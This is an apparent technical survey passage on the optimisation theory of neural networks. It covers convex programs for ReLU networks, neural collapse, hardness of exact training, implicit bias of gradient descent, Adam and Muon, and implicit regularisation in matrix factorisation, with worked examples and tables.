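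A penalty on lengths tends to set most of the vectors to exactly zero. Statisticians call this method the group Lasso. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (2023) uses Lasso models to describe stationary points as well as global optima. Wang and colleagues showed that every optimal network can be obtained from a solution of the convex program by reordering units or splitting a unit into parallel copies.

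The difficulty is the number of patterns, P. If each input has d numbers, the program has 2dP variables and 2NP inequalities. The table gives these sizes for inputs without special alignments. For such inputs, P is 2 · [C(N−1, 0) + … + C(N−1, d−1)], where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Examples | Numbers per input | Patterns | Variables | Inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
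| 50 | 2 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 50,000 (as in CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ |

For a fixed d, the running time grows as a power of N, which is why Pilanci and Ergen call their method polynomial-time. But the exponent is about 3d, so nobody can solve the full program for ordinary image data.

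### The function that the smallest weights compute

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the interpolating solution with the smallest weights. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out what this means for the function when the input is a single number. They measured the cost of a network as half the sum of its squared weights, leaving out the biases, which are the constants that shift the point where each unit switches on. The lowest cost at which a network with one hidden layer can compute f is

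max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total amount by which the slope changes from left to right. The other term is the absolute value of the sum of the slopes at the far left and far right. Connecting the training points with straight lines always gives the lowest possible penalty for a function that passes through them, as long as the slopes beyond the outermost points are also chosen to minimise the penalty.

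Other functions can have the same size penalty. For example, straight lines between the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have slopes 0, 1 and 2, so the slope changes by 2 in total. The function max(0, 2x − 3) also passes through all four points, and its slope changes by 2 in a single step. A network can compute the first function with two units and the second with one, and the penalty is 2 in both cases. But on the new input x = 1.5, the first function gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, even though both networks are global optima of the training loss with the smallest possible weights.

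Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units to fit ten points, using a penalty strength of 10⁻⁵. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions. So even if we could prove that training finds the smallest weights, we would not always know which function the network computes.

The result also depends on leaving the biases out of the penalty; Savarese and colleagues note that including them would change it substantially. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula to networks that take several numbers as input. The extended formula replaces the second derivative with a more complicated measure of curvature, built from averages of the function's derivatives over flat slices of the input space.

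### Neural collapse

For deep classifiers, the best-known result of this kind concerns only the last layers. At the end of training, these networks often show a pattern called neural collapse. All training examples of a class produce nearly the same features in the last hidden layer. The average features of the classes, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Each class's output weights line up with that class's average.

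To explain this, theorists treat the features of each training example as variables that training can set directly, and ignore the layers that compute them. This is called the unconstrained features model. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) proved that the global optima of a penalised objective in this model are exactly the collapsed arrangements. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) added that the objective has no other local minima, and that it curves downwards in some direction at every other stationary point. Gradient descent can therefore be expected to find a global optimum in this simplified model.

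A real network has to compute its features from the inputs, and weight decay normally applies to all its weights rather than to the features. The simplified model leaves out the inputs, so its optimum is the same for correct labels as for random ones. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022), which covers squared error, refers to experiments in which highly overparameterised networks fitted random labels and still collapsed. Neural collapse on the training examples is therefore not evidence of good generalisation.

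*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) criticises the simplified model for ignoring the data, and proves a result about training the whole network. If the network has a wide first layer and ends in at least two linear layers, gradient descent with weight decay reaches low training error and balances the linear layers against each other. These two properties are enough to make the features of each class nearly identical. Proving that the class averages also spread out requires the further assumption that the solution is nearly optimal or stable under large learning rates.

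Many current optimisers, such as AdamW, apply weight decay by shrinking the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, so they do not minimise the objective in the theorems. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) compares the two forms of weight decay and finds that the choice between them affects whether collapse emerges.

### Checking a trained network

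The convergence proofs for very wide networks don't show that training finds these optima, because they concern the training loss without a penalty. For the penalised objective, Wang and colleagues show that if a network with one hidden layer has at least N + 1 + m* units, then from any setting of the weights there is a path to a global optimum along which the objective never rises. But gradient descent isn't guaranteed to follow that path, and they say only that it is reasonable to expect gradient descent to do better at such widths.

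Another approach is to check the network after training. Pilanci and Ergen note that the dual of their convex program bounds how far any network is from the optimum. A dual problem supplies lower bounds on the value of the original one. Here, choose any list z of N numbers, one per example, such that

|Σ_i z_i · max(0, u·x_i)| ≤ β for every u of length 1

Then no network of any width has a penalised objective below

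½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖²

A network's duality gap is the difference between its objective and this lower bound. A gap of zero proves that the network is a global optimum, and a small gap proves that its objective is close to the lowest possible value. Neither proof requires knowing how the network was trained.

A case that Wang and colleagues use has one unit, the single input 1 and the label 1. With β = ½, the objective is

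½ · (1 − α · max(0, u))² + ¼ · (u² + α²)

The objective's lowest value is 0.375, at u = α = 1/√2. Suppose training starts at u = −1 and α = 1. The unit is off, so only the penalty acts, and gradient flow shrinks both weights to zero, where the objective is 0.5. Any z with |z| ≤ ½ gives a lower bound on the minimum. Choosing z = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.255, which proves that the trained network's objective is at most 0.245 above the minimum. The best choice, z = ½, gives a bound of 0.375 and therefore the exact gap, 0.125.

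A natural candidate for z is the list of the network's errors (label minus output). If this list violates the condition for some u, adding a small unit with weights in the direction of u would lower the objective. Scaling the list down until it satisfies the condition gives a valid bound. In the one-unit case, the error is 1, and scaling it down to ½ gives the best bound.

Verifying the condition for every u takes the most computation. The sum is neither convex nor concave in u, so an exact check generally has to solve a convex problem for each on-off pattern. Wang and colleagues describe a test for global optimality that runs in time polynomial in N, but it also uses the full list of patterns. A search over only some directions can rule out global optimality but cannot prove it.

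When the penalty is weak, we can learn little about the weights even from an exact certificate. In the experiment by Savarese and colleagues, a network with the same fit but twice the minimum size penalty would have an objective only about 0.00004 higher. The weights could therefore be far larger than necessary even when the gap looks negligible beside the training loss.

### Stationary points as optima with patterns missing

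Wang and colleagues also found out what ordinary training achieves when it misses the global optimum. Because the gradient of a ReLU network is undefined at its kinks, they used Clarke stationary points, where some weighted average of the nearby gradients is zero. Earlier work had shown that the limit points of stochastic gradient descent are almost surely Clarke stationary.

They proved that every Clarke stationary point of the penalised objective corresponds to a global optimum of a smaller convex program, which includes only the patterns that the network's units produce. A pattern records whether u·x is positive, zero or negative for each example. The network's shortfall is the difference between the lowest values of the smaller program and the full one. In the one-unit case, training ended at u = 0, so the smaller program includes only the "zero" pattern. Its lowest value is 0.5, which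 is 0.125 above the full program's because the "positive" pattern is missing.

So a network at a stationary point makes the best use of the patterns it has. The theorem doesn't determine which patterns those are, since they depend on the starting weights and the path of training. It also applies to stationary points that are not local optima, such as u = α = 0, where increasing both weights equally by a small amount lowers the objective.

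Pilanci and Ergen compared stochastic gradient descent with the convex optimum on very small datasets, training each ReLU network ten times. On five examples with one input number each, they tried 8, 15 and 50 units. Runs got stuck above the optimum when there were few units, and more runs reached it as the number of units increased. On 50 examples with two input numbers each, most runs of a 50-unit network ended slightly above the optimum. A reduced convex program with only 50 randomly chosen patterns could also do better than gradient descent.

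Pilanci and Ergen used gradient descent to train a network with 12 units on 106 examples from two classes of CIFAR-10. They then took the patterns from the trained network, added random ones and solved the resulting convex program. The solution had a lower objective and higher test accuracy than gradient descent achieved. The theorem on missing patterns helps to explain this result. A network that has fully converged is already optimal for its own patterns, so the improvement probably came from the added ones, although some runs may not have converged.

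Gradient descent did reach the optimum in other cases. In the example with three inputs and six patterns, Wang and colleagues twice trained a network with five units, and both times the units ended up as parallel copies of the single optimal unit. Pilanci and Ergen also trained a convolutional network on 387 examples. This network was linear, so it had no on-off patterns for training to miss, and all five runs reached the convex optimum with nearly the same filters.

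### How hard exact training is

Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer of a given width can fit a set of examples exactly, even with only two numbers per input. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. Pilanci and Ergen's program runs in polynomial time for two numbers per input, but it solves a different problem. Its objective includes a penalty, and its network may need about as many units as there are examples.

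The hardness results concern networks with fewer units than examples. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training two units is NP-hard, but also gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one unit per example.

To work out more precisely how long exact training must take, some researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which the logic problem 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation.

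The NP-hardness results don't use ETH and are unaffected. For example, *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that finding the best-fitting single ReLU is NP-hard. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality*, had used ETH to show that the exponent of N must grow in proportion to d for a single ReLU. This ruled out running times such as N^√d, which NP-hardness alone does not exclude.

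| Claim about exact or near-exact training | Assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial time with two numbers per input (Froese and Hertrich) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No polynomial time for one unit (*Tight Hardness Results*) | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Exponent of N proportional to d for one unit (Froese and colleagues) | ETH | Lost its support |
| The same for an exact fit with four units (Froese and Hertrich) | ETH | Lost its support |
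| Time exponential in N for one unit (*Tight Hardness Results*) | ETH | Lost its support |
| Time bounds in terms of the permitted error, for several units (*Tight Hardness Results*) | Gap-ETH, which implies ETH | Lost its support |
| Time exponential in 1/ε² to come within ε of the best fit, for one unit (*Tight Hardness Results*) | A hypothesis about finding dense subgraphs | Does not assume ETH |

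The bounds that were derived from ETH may still be true, since the failure of ETH does not make its implications false, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Froese and colleagues also proved a weaker result without ETH. No algorithm can train a single unit exactly in a running time where the exponent of N is the same for every d, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are equal.

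The refutation has no immediate practical effect on training. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

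## Linear models, where the selected solution can be calculated

Implicit-bias theory starts from the training method instead of a penalised objective. It works best for linear models, where we can often calculate which zero-loss solution training reaches.

### Why gradient descent from the origin finds the smallest weights

Take a linear model with output w·x and the loss ½ · Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². Its gradient is

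Σ (w·x_i − y_i) · x_i

which is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. If training starts at the origin, the weights are therefore always a sum of multiples of the inputs. Mathematicians say that they stay in the span of the inputs.

Suppose training converges to an interpolating solution w*, and let w′ be any other interpolating solution. Both give the same output on every training input, so their difference z = w′ − w* satisfies z·x_i = 0 for every i. This makes z perpendicular to every input, and so also to w*. By Pythagoras' theorem,

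‖w′‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖z‖²

so w′ is longer than w*. Gradient descent from the origin finds the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. From any other start, the same argument shows that it finds the solution nearest to that start.

The proof does not depend on the step size. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that it also covers stochastic gradient descent, momentum from a zero start, and any other loss minimized only when the output equals the label. Kernel regression selects its solution in the same way, with the gradients of the network's output in place of the inputs.

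### Changing the update rule

Sign descent uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves every weight by the same amount. In the example with the input (1, 2) and the label 5, both weights rise together from the origin until they reach (5/3, 5/3), where w1 + 2·w2 = 5. No solution has a largest entry below 5/3, because w1 + 2·w2 can be at most three times the largest entry.

Sign descent and gradient descent are both forms of steepest descent, which picks the move that lowers the loss fastest for its size. Gradient descent measures size by Euclidean length, and sign descent measures it by the largest absolute entry. Coordinate descent uses the sum of absolute values, so each step changes only the weight with the steepest slope. In the example, it reaches (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

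With one training example, steepest descent from the origin always finds the smallest solution, as measured by its own norm. The gradient is always a multiple of the one input, so the method can keep moving in the same direction. With more examples, the relative sizes of their errors change during training, and the method can miss the smallest solution. Gunasekar and colleagues show this with the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and the labels 1 and 10, using a norm between the Euclidean length and the sum of absolute values. Even with infinitely small steps, steepest descent did not reach the smallest solution.

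Sign descent also fails to find the solution with the smallest maximum absolute entry on these two examples. If its steps are very small and shrink with the error, it ends near (0.33, 4.83, −4.17), where that maximum is 4.83. But (1, 4.5, −4.5) fits both examples too, with a maximum of 4.5. So in regression, knowing which norm an optimiser uses for its steps is not enough to identify the solution it reaches.

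### Changing how the weights enter the model

We can also keep gradient descent and write each weight of the linear model as

w_i = u_i² − v_i²

and train the u_i and v_i. This is called a diagonal linear network with two layers. It can represent exactly the same functions as before, but its weights move differently. Under gradient flow,

dw_i/dt = −4 · (u_i² + v_i²) · ∂L/∂w_i

so a weight moves faster when its u_i or v_i is already large. Small early differences between weights grow, which favours solutions with a few large weights.

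Let every u_i and v_i start at the same value α, so the model's output starts at zero. Solving the equations for the two-weight example gives the following results.

| Training method | Final weights | Output on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on w from the origin | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Sign descent on w from the origin | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Gradient flow on u and v, α = 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
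| Gradient flow on u and v, α = 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| Gradient flow on u and v, α = 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| Gradient flow on u and v, α = 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |
| Limit as α shrinks to zero | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

All these solutions have zero training loss. Under the earlier rule (5, 0), the correct output is 5, so the smallest initializations give the worst predictions. The true rule and (0, 2.5) each have one non-zero weight, so a preference for few non-zero weights cannot distinguish between them.

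### Mirror flow

A general theorem explains these results. Suppose the weights w of a linear model are a function of some underlying parameters θ, such as the u_i and v_i. Gradient flow on θ then moves w according to

dw/dt = −H · ∇L(w)

where the matrix H comes from the derivatives of w with respect to θ. Suppose also that there is a convex function ψ, called a potential, whose matrix of second derivatives is the inverse of H all along the path. Multiplying both sides by that inverse gives

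d/dt ∇ψ(w) = −∇L(w)

This is called mirror flow. The weights may now leave the span of the inputs, but the change in ∇ψ(w) stays in it, because the right side is still a sum of multiples of the inputs.

The theorem measures distance from the start w0 with the Bregman divergence:

D(w, w0) = ψ(w) − ψ(w0) − ∇ψ(w0)·(w − w0)

D(w, w0) is the height of ψ at w above its tangent plane at w0, and it is never negative. When ψ is half the squared length of w, D is half the squared distance between w and w0. Min and colleagues explain that if mirror flow converges to an interpolating solution w*, then w* minimises D(w, w0) among all interpolating solutions.

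They prove this by checking the KKT conditions, which are enough here because the problem is convex. We can also compare w* with another interpolating solution w′ directly:

D(w′, w0) − D(w*, w0) = D(w′, w*) + (∇ψ(w*) − ∇ψ(w0))·(w′ − w*)

The last term is zero because its first factor lies in the span of the inputs and w′ − w* is perpendicular to every input. The remaining term cannot be negative, so w′ is at least as far from the start as w*.

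For the two-layer diagonal network, the product u_i·v_i never changes during training and stays at α². It follows that u_i² + v_i² = √(w_i² + 4α⁴), so H depends only on w. Integrating its inverse twice gives the potential. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, derived it in this form, up to a constant factor:

Q(w) = Σ [ w_i · arcsinh(w_i / 2α²) − √(w_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α² ]

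If gradient flow from the equal start reaches zero loss, it finds the interpolating solution with the lowest Q. In the two-weight example, that solution satisfies arcsinh(w2/2α²) = 2 arcsinh(w1/2α²), which gives the table's values.

The potential exists only if H depends on the parameters only through w, at least along the path, and the inverse of H is the matrix of second derivatives of a single convex function. Min and colleagues say that this limits the method to very specific network structures. Besides diagonal networks, it covers certain linear convolutional networks, which become diagonal when we describe their inputs by frequencies. In these networks, small initial parameters favour models that use few frequencies.

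### How small is a small start

In the kernel regime, where α is large, Q is close to Σ w_i² / (4α²), so training selects the solution with the smallest sum of squares. When α is small, Q divided by log(1/α²) is approximately the sum of absolute values, so training selects the solution with the smallest such sum. Woodworth and colleagues call this the rich limit.

Unequal starting values change the selected solution when they are large. In the two-weight example, starting u1 and v1 at twice the value of u2 and v2 moves the large-start solution from (1, 2) to (2.5, 1.25), but the limit for very small starts is still (0, 2.5). Min and colleagues describe a deeper diagonal network, with its last layer starting at zero, in which the relative sizes of the other starting weights still affect the solution however small those weights are.

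As α shrinks, the solution can approach the rich limit extremely slowly, because the approximation error falls only like 1/log(1/α²). In the two-weight example, α = 0.01 is small enough because the second input number is twice the first. If the input is instead (1, 1.1) and the label is 1.1, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1), but training with α = 0.01 ends at about (0.32, 0.71). Reducing the first weight to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems require an exponentially small α. Training also starts very slowly when α is this small, because the weights begin near the origin, which is a stationary point.

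Adding a third layer, so that w_i = u_i³ − v_i³, removes much of this difficulty. With the input (1, 1.1) and α = 0.01, the first weight ends at about 0.001 instead of 0.32. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the two limits are the same at every depth of two or more, but with three or more layers α only has to be polynomially small.

Where training starts can determine whether a model predicts well. Woodworth and colleagues consider labels that depend on only r of d input numbers, with random inputs and a little noise. In the rich limit, a number of examples proportional to r · log d is enough for good predictions. In the kernel regime, good predictions require a number proportional to d, even though training can fit a much smaller set of examples perfectly. The rich limit has this advantage because its bias matches the task, and the advantage would disappear if all d input numbers mattered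 equally.

### The selected solution need not have the smallest weights

Woodworth and colleagues showed that gradient flow on u and v in the two-layer diagonal network does not find the zero-loss setting nearest to its starting point. Both solutions approach the smallest sum of absolute values as α shrinks, but the nearest setting needs only a polynomially small α.

With three layers, the two criteria can lead to different solutions even in the limit. The smallest sum of squared parameters that produces a weight w_i = u_i³ − v_i³ is |w_i|^(2/3). Suppose the input (2, 5, 0) has label 5 and the input (0, 1, −1) has label 0. The weight vectors (0, 1, 1) and (2.5, 0, 0) both fit these examples.

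| Solution | Sum of absolute values | Smallest sum of squared u and v, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 1.84 |

Gradient flow from tiny, equal initial parameters approaches (0, 1, 1), so we know exactly which solution training selects here. This solution globally minimizes the sum of absolute values, but it is only a local minimum for the size of the parameters that training adjusts, because the parameters for (2.5, 0, 0) are smaller.

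### Finite steps

Mirror flow takes infinitely small steps. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that mirror descent, which takes finite steps in ∇ψ(w), selects the same solution at any step size for which it reaches zero loss. But with finite steps, gradient descent on u and v only approximates mirror descent.

Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, worked out the effect of this mismatch for any number of layers. They treat the difference between the two methods as a small error at each step and add up the errors over the whole run. The final solution is the one the gradient-flow formula gives for a slightly shifted starting point. The shift is at most a constant times the largest step size, so it vanishes as the steps shrink to zero.

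In the two-layer, two-weight example with α = 0.5, gradient flow ends at (0.66, 2.17), while gradient descent with a step size of 0.02 ends at (0.72, 2.14). The finite steps have the same effect as starting both weights at smaller values. This effective starting value shrinks more for the second weight, whose gradient is twice as large, so the first weight ends up larger than under gradient flow.

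Earlier results for more than two layers required exponentially small steps. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut also prove that the weights converge to a zero-loss solution, which Woodworth and colleagues had assumed. Their theorem still requires the step size to shrink at least as fast as the inverse square of the number of layers. The example's step of 0.02 is larger than the theorem permits, and they report that their own experiments also suggest the limit is stricter than necessary. Their bound on the shift contains the Bregman divergence between the start and a solution. This divergence grows without limit as the start approaches zero, so the guarantee is weakest for the very small starts that favour sparse solutions.

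### Classification and the largest margin

For a linear classifier, the long-run result does not depend on the start at all. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and suppose some weights classify every training example correctly, so that the data are linearly separable. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−y_i · w·x_i), and like the logistic loss it only approaches zero as the weights grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent

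w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ solves the margin problem. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. Since log t grows faster than ρ(t) in both cases, the direction of the weights tends to the direction of ŵ. The theorem also covers the logistic loss and holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size.

This result occurs because each example contributes to the gradient of the loss in proportion to exp(−y_i · w·x_i). If one example has an output of 10 on the correct side and another has 20, the second contributes only about 0.00005 times as much per unit of input. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the support vectors, which are the examples closest to the decision boundary. The direction of the weights becomes a sum of positive multiples of these examples, which is the KKT condition of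 the margin problem. Because that problem is convex for linear models, the direction is globally optimal.

A loss whose tail falls off more slowly puts too little weight on the closest examples. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the largest margin.

### What the limit means for finite training

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. We can calculate the consequences with a single example, the input (1, 2) with label +1. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2). If gradient flow starts at (3, 0), the quantity 2·w1 − w2 stays at 6 throughout, as it did with squared error. The angle between the weights and the maximum-margin direction then satisfies

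tan(angle) = 6 / log(1/loss)

| Training loss | Weights | Angle from the maximum-margin direction | Output on the new input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the start) | (3, 0) | 63° | 3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | (5.16, 4.33) | 23° | 0.84 |
| 10⁻¹² | (7.93, 9.85) | 12° | −1.93 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | (48.5, 90.9) | 1.5° | −42.5 |

The maximum-margin classifier puts the input (1, −1) in the negative class. The classifier being trained puts it in the positive class until the loss falls below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, long after most people would have stopped training. Getting within one degree of the maximum-margin direction would take a training time of about 4 × 10¹⁴⁸.

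The theorem holds for all initial weights, but they can still determine some of the predictions after any realistic training time. Starting with small weights reduces this effect. From (0.03, 0), the angle is only 0.25° when the loss reaches 10⁻⁶. With several training examples, however, some error usually remains even when training starts at the origin, because examples that are not support vectors also move the weights early in training.

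The rate is slow partly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, which makes the steps smaller. Soudry and colleagues report that a later method, which rescales the gradient to keep the steps from shrinking so fast, reduces the error at a rate of log t/√t.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, or epochs, and evaluated it on held-out validation images.

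| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the share of wrong answers fell. The linear theory predicts such a rise, because growing weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining errors. Someone who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would have kept a less accurate network. But the theorem does not cover the whole network, because its layers all change together. The experiment is therefore consistent with a growing margin but does not show that the margin caused the improvement. Accuracy also rose by only 0.2 percentage points after epoch 400.

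### Adam, Muon and the choice of norm

Steepest descent is more predictable in classification than in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for the exponential loss on separable data, steepest descent in any norm converges to the direction with the largest margin in that norm, from any start and with any sufficiently small steps. If the only training input is (1, 2), in the positive class, gradient descent converges to the direction (1, 2), sign descent to (1, 1) and coordinate descent to (0, 1). On the input (3, −2), gradient descent and coordinate descent then predict the negative class, while sign descent predicts the positive class.

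Adam, one of the most common optimisers for neural networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without the averaging, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign. This idealised version is sign descent, so on separable data it favours classifiers whose largest weight is small. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam with the averaging on a small dataset for two million epochs, and it did not reach the Euclidean maximum-margin direction that gradient descent approached.

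Adam matches sign descent only approximately, because it adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are far smaller than this constant, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and the updates resemble gradient descent with momentum. The norm that determines the selected solution can therefore differ between realistic training losses and the long-run limit.

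AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this sum stays finite on separable data, because the gradients shrink quickly. Early gradients therefore keep their influence, and the final direction of the weights can depend on the starting weights and the step size.

Muon is a newer optimiser for weights arranged in a matrix. A matrix stretches inputs by different factors in different directions, called its singular values. Muon changes the update matrix so that all its non-zero singular values are approximately 1. If they were exactly 1 and Muon used no momentum, it would be steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. The theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues implies that, with suitable step sizes, a linear classifier with a matrix of weights trained by this idealised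 Muon approaches the largest margin relative to the spectral norm. When the weights form a single vector, the update has only one singular value, its Euclidean length, so idealised Muon moves in the same direction as gradient descent.

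## Matrix factorisation and the search for a quantity that training minimises

In most of the linear models above, training selects a solution that minimises some quantity, such as the sum of squared weights or the potential Q, among all the solutions that fit. If every network had such a quantity, theorists could ignore the path that training takes and ask whether solutions with a small value of it also predict well. Much of the work on this idea concerns matrix factorisation, which is only slightly more complicated than a diagonal network.

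### Completing a matrix

MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, contains a table of about 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. More than 90% of the table is empty. Matrix completion means predicting the missing entries of such a table from the observed ones, which serve as the training examples.

The training loss does not depend on the missing entries, so they can be filled with any numbers without changing it. Most methods therefore assume the full matrix has low rank. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same row, as if each film had a single appeal score and people differed only in how strongly they responded to it.

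In matrix factorisation, the matrix is written as a product, W = W2·W1, and both factors are trained by gradient descent. This model is a linear network with one hidden layer. Theorists usually make the factors large enough for the product to equal any matrix, so the network does not force the rank to be low.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, found that gradient descent often recovered low-rank matrices. In one experiment, they trained on 300 measurements of a symmetric 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, but gradient descent still reconstructed it well when the starting factors and steps were small. The solutions also had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

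"Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" conjectures that if gradient flow converges to a matrix that fits the measurements, then in the limit as the starting factors shrink to zero, that matrix has the smallest nuclear norm of all those that fit. The formal conjecture concerns symmetric matrices of the form U·Uᵀ, which have no negative eigenvalues.

### Evidence for the conjecture, and doubts

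Let A_i be the matrix of weights in measurement i. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for the case where these matrices commute, meaning that A_i·A_j = A_j·A_i for every pair. The matrices then share a set of eigenvectors, so training from a multiple of the identity matrix changes only the eigenvalues of the product. This reduces the problem to a diagonal network, where training from a tiny starting point leads towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which here is the nuclear norm.

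The matrices that represent measurements of single entries generally do not commute. If A_1 and A_2 are two such matrices, moving a little along A_1, then along A_2, then back along each, leaves the learned matrix displaced in a direction that neither one provides. Such loops could in principle lead gradient flow to other solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues expected the errors to change too smoothly during training for this to matter.

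They also searched 3 × 3 matrices systematically, using 15 patterns of four observed entries and 10,000 combinations of values for each pattern. In the cases that had a valid solution, small starts led to nuclear norms that were minimal to within possible numerical error. The match was looser on the MovieLens table:

| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
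| Gradient descent on two factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

The factorised model predicted slightly better than the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledged visible gaps in some of their other experiments, but did not determine whether numerical limits or a flaw in the conjecture caused them.

When many entries are observed, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is usually also the one with the lowest rank, so experiments cannot show whether training favours low nuclear norm or low rank. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) therefore studied 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 with few observed entries. Gradient descent reached solutions with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and they reconstructed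 the missing entries more accurately. Effective rank is a smooth version of rank, defined as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to add up to one. Two equal singular values give 2, and one dominant singular value gives a value just above 1.

Products of three or four matrices had a stronger preference for low effective rank. With N factors of matched size at the start, Arora and colleagues showed that a singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to

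N · σ^(2 − 2/N)

multiplied by the slope of the loss in its direction. For equal slopes, a singular value of 0.001 moves 1,000 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 when there are two factors, and 10,000 times more slowly when there are three. Large singular values therefore pull ahead of small ones, and extra depth widens the gap.

But training does not always lead to the lowest-rank solution either. Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors, and constructed a case in which training produces a matrix with the 2×2 block (1, 0), (0, 1) and zeros elsewhere. Replacing that block with (1, 1), (1, 1) fits the same measurements and gives the same nuclear norm, 2, but lowers the rank from two to one. Changing the block's off-diagonal zeros to 0.5 also preserves the fit, and changes the two singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. The sum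 of their square roots, which approximates rank more closely than the nuclear norm does, then falls from 2 to 1.93. The matrix that training produces is a global optimum for the nuclear norm but not even a local optimum for the sum of square roots.

### A 2 × 2 matrix whose norm grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, showed that no norm can describe the selected solution in general. Their example is a 2 × 2 matrix with one missing entry, w, in the top left corner. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, and the bottom right entry is 0. Every value of w fits:

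| Missing entry w | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

Minimising the nuclear norm requires w = 0, and minimising any other norm also keeps w within a bounded range, but lowering the effective rank requires w to grow without bound.

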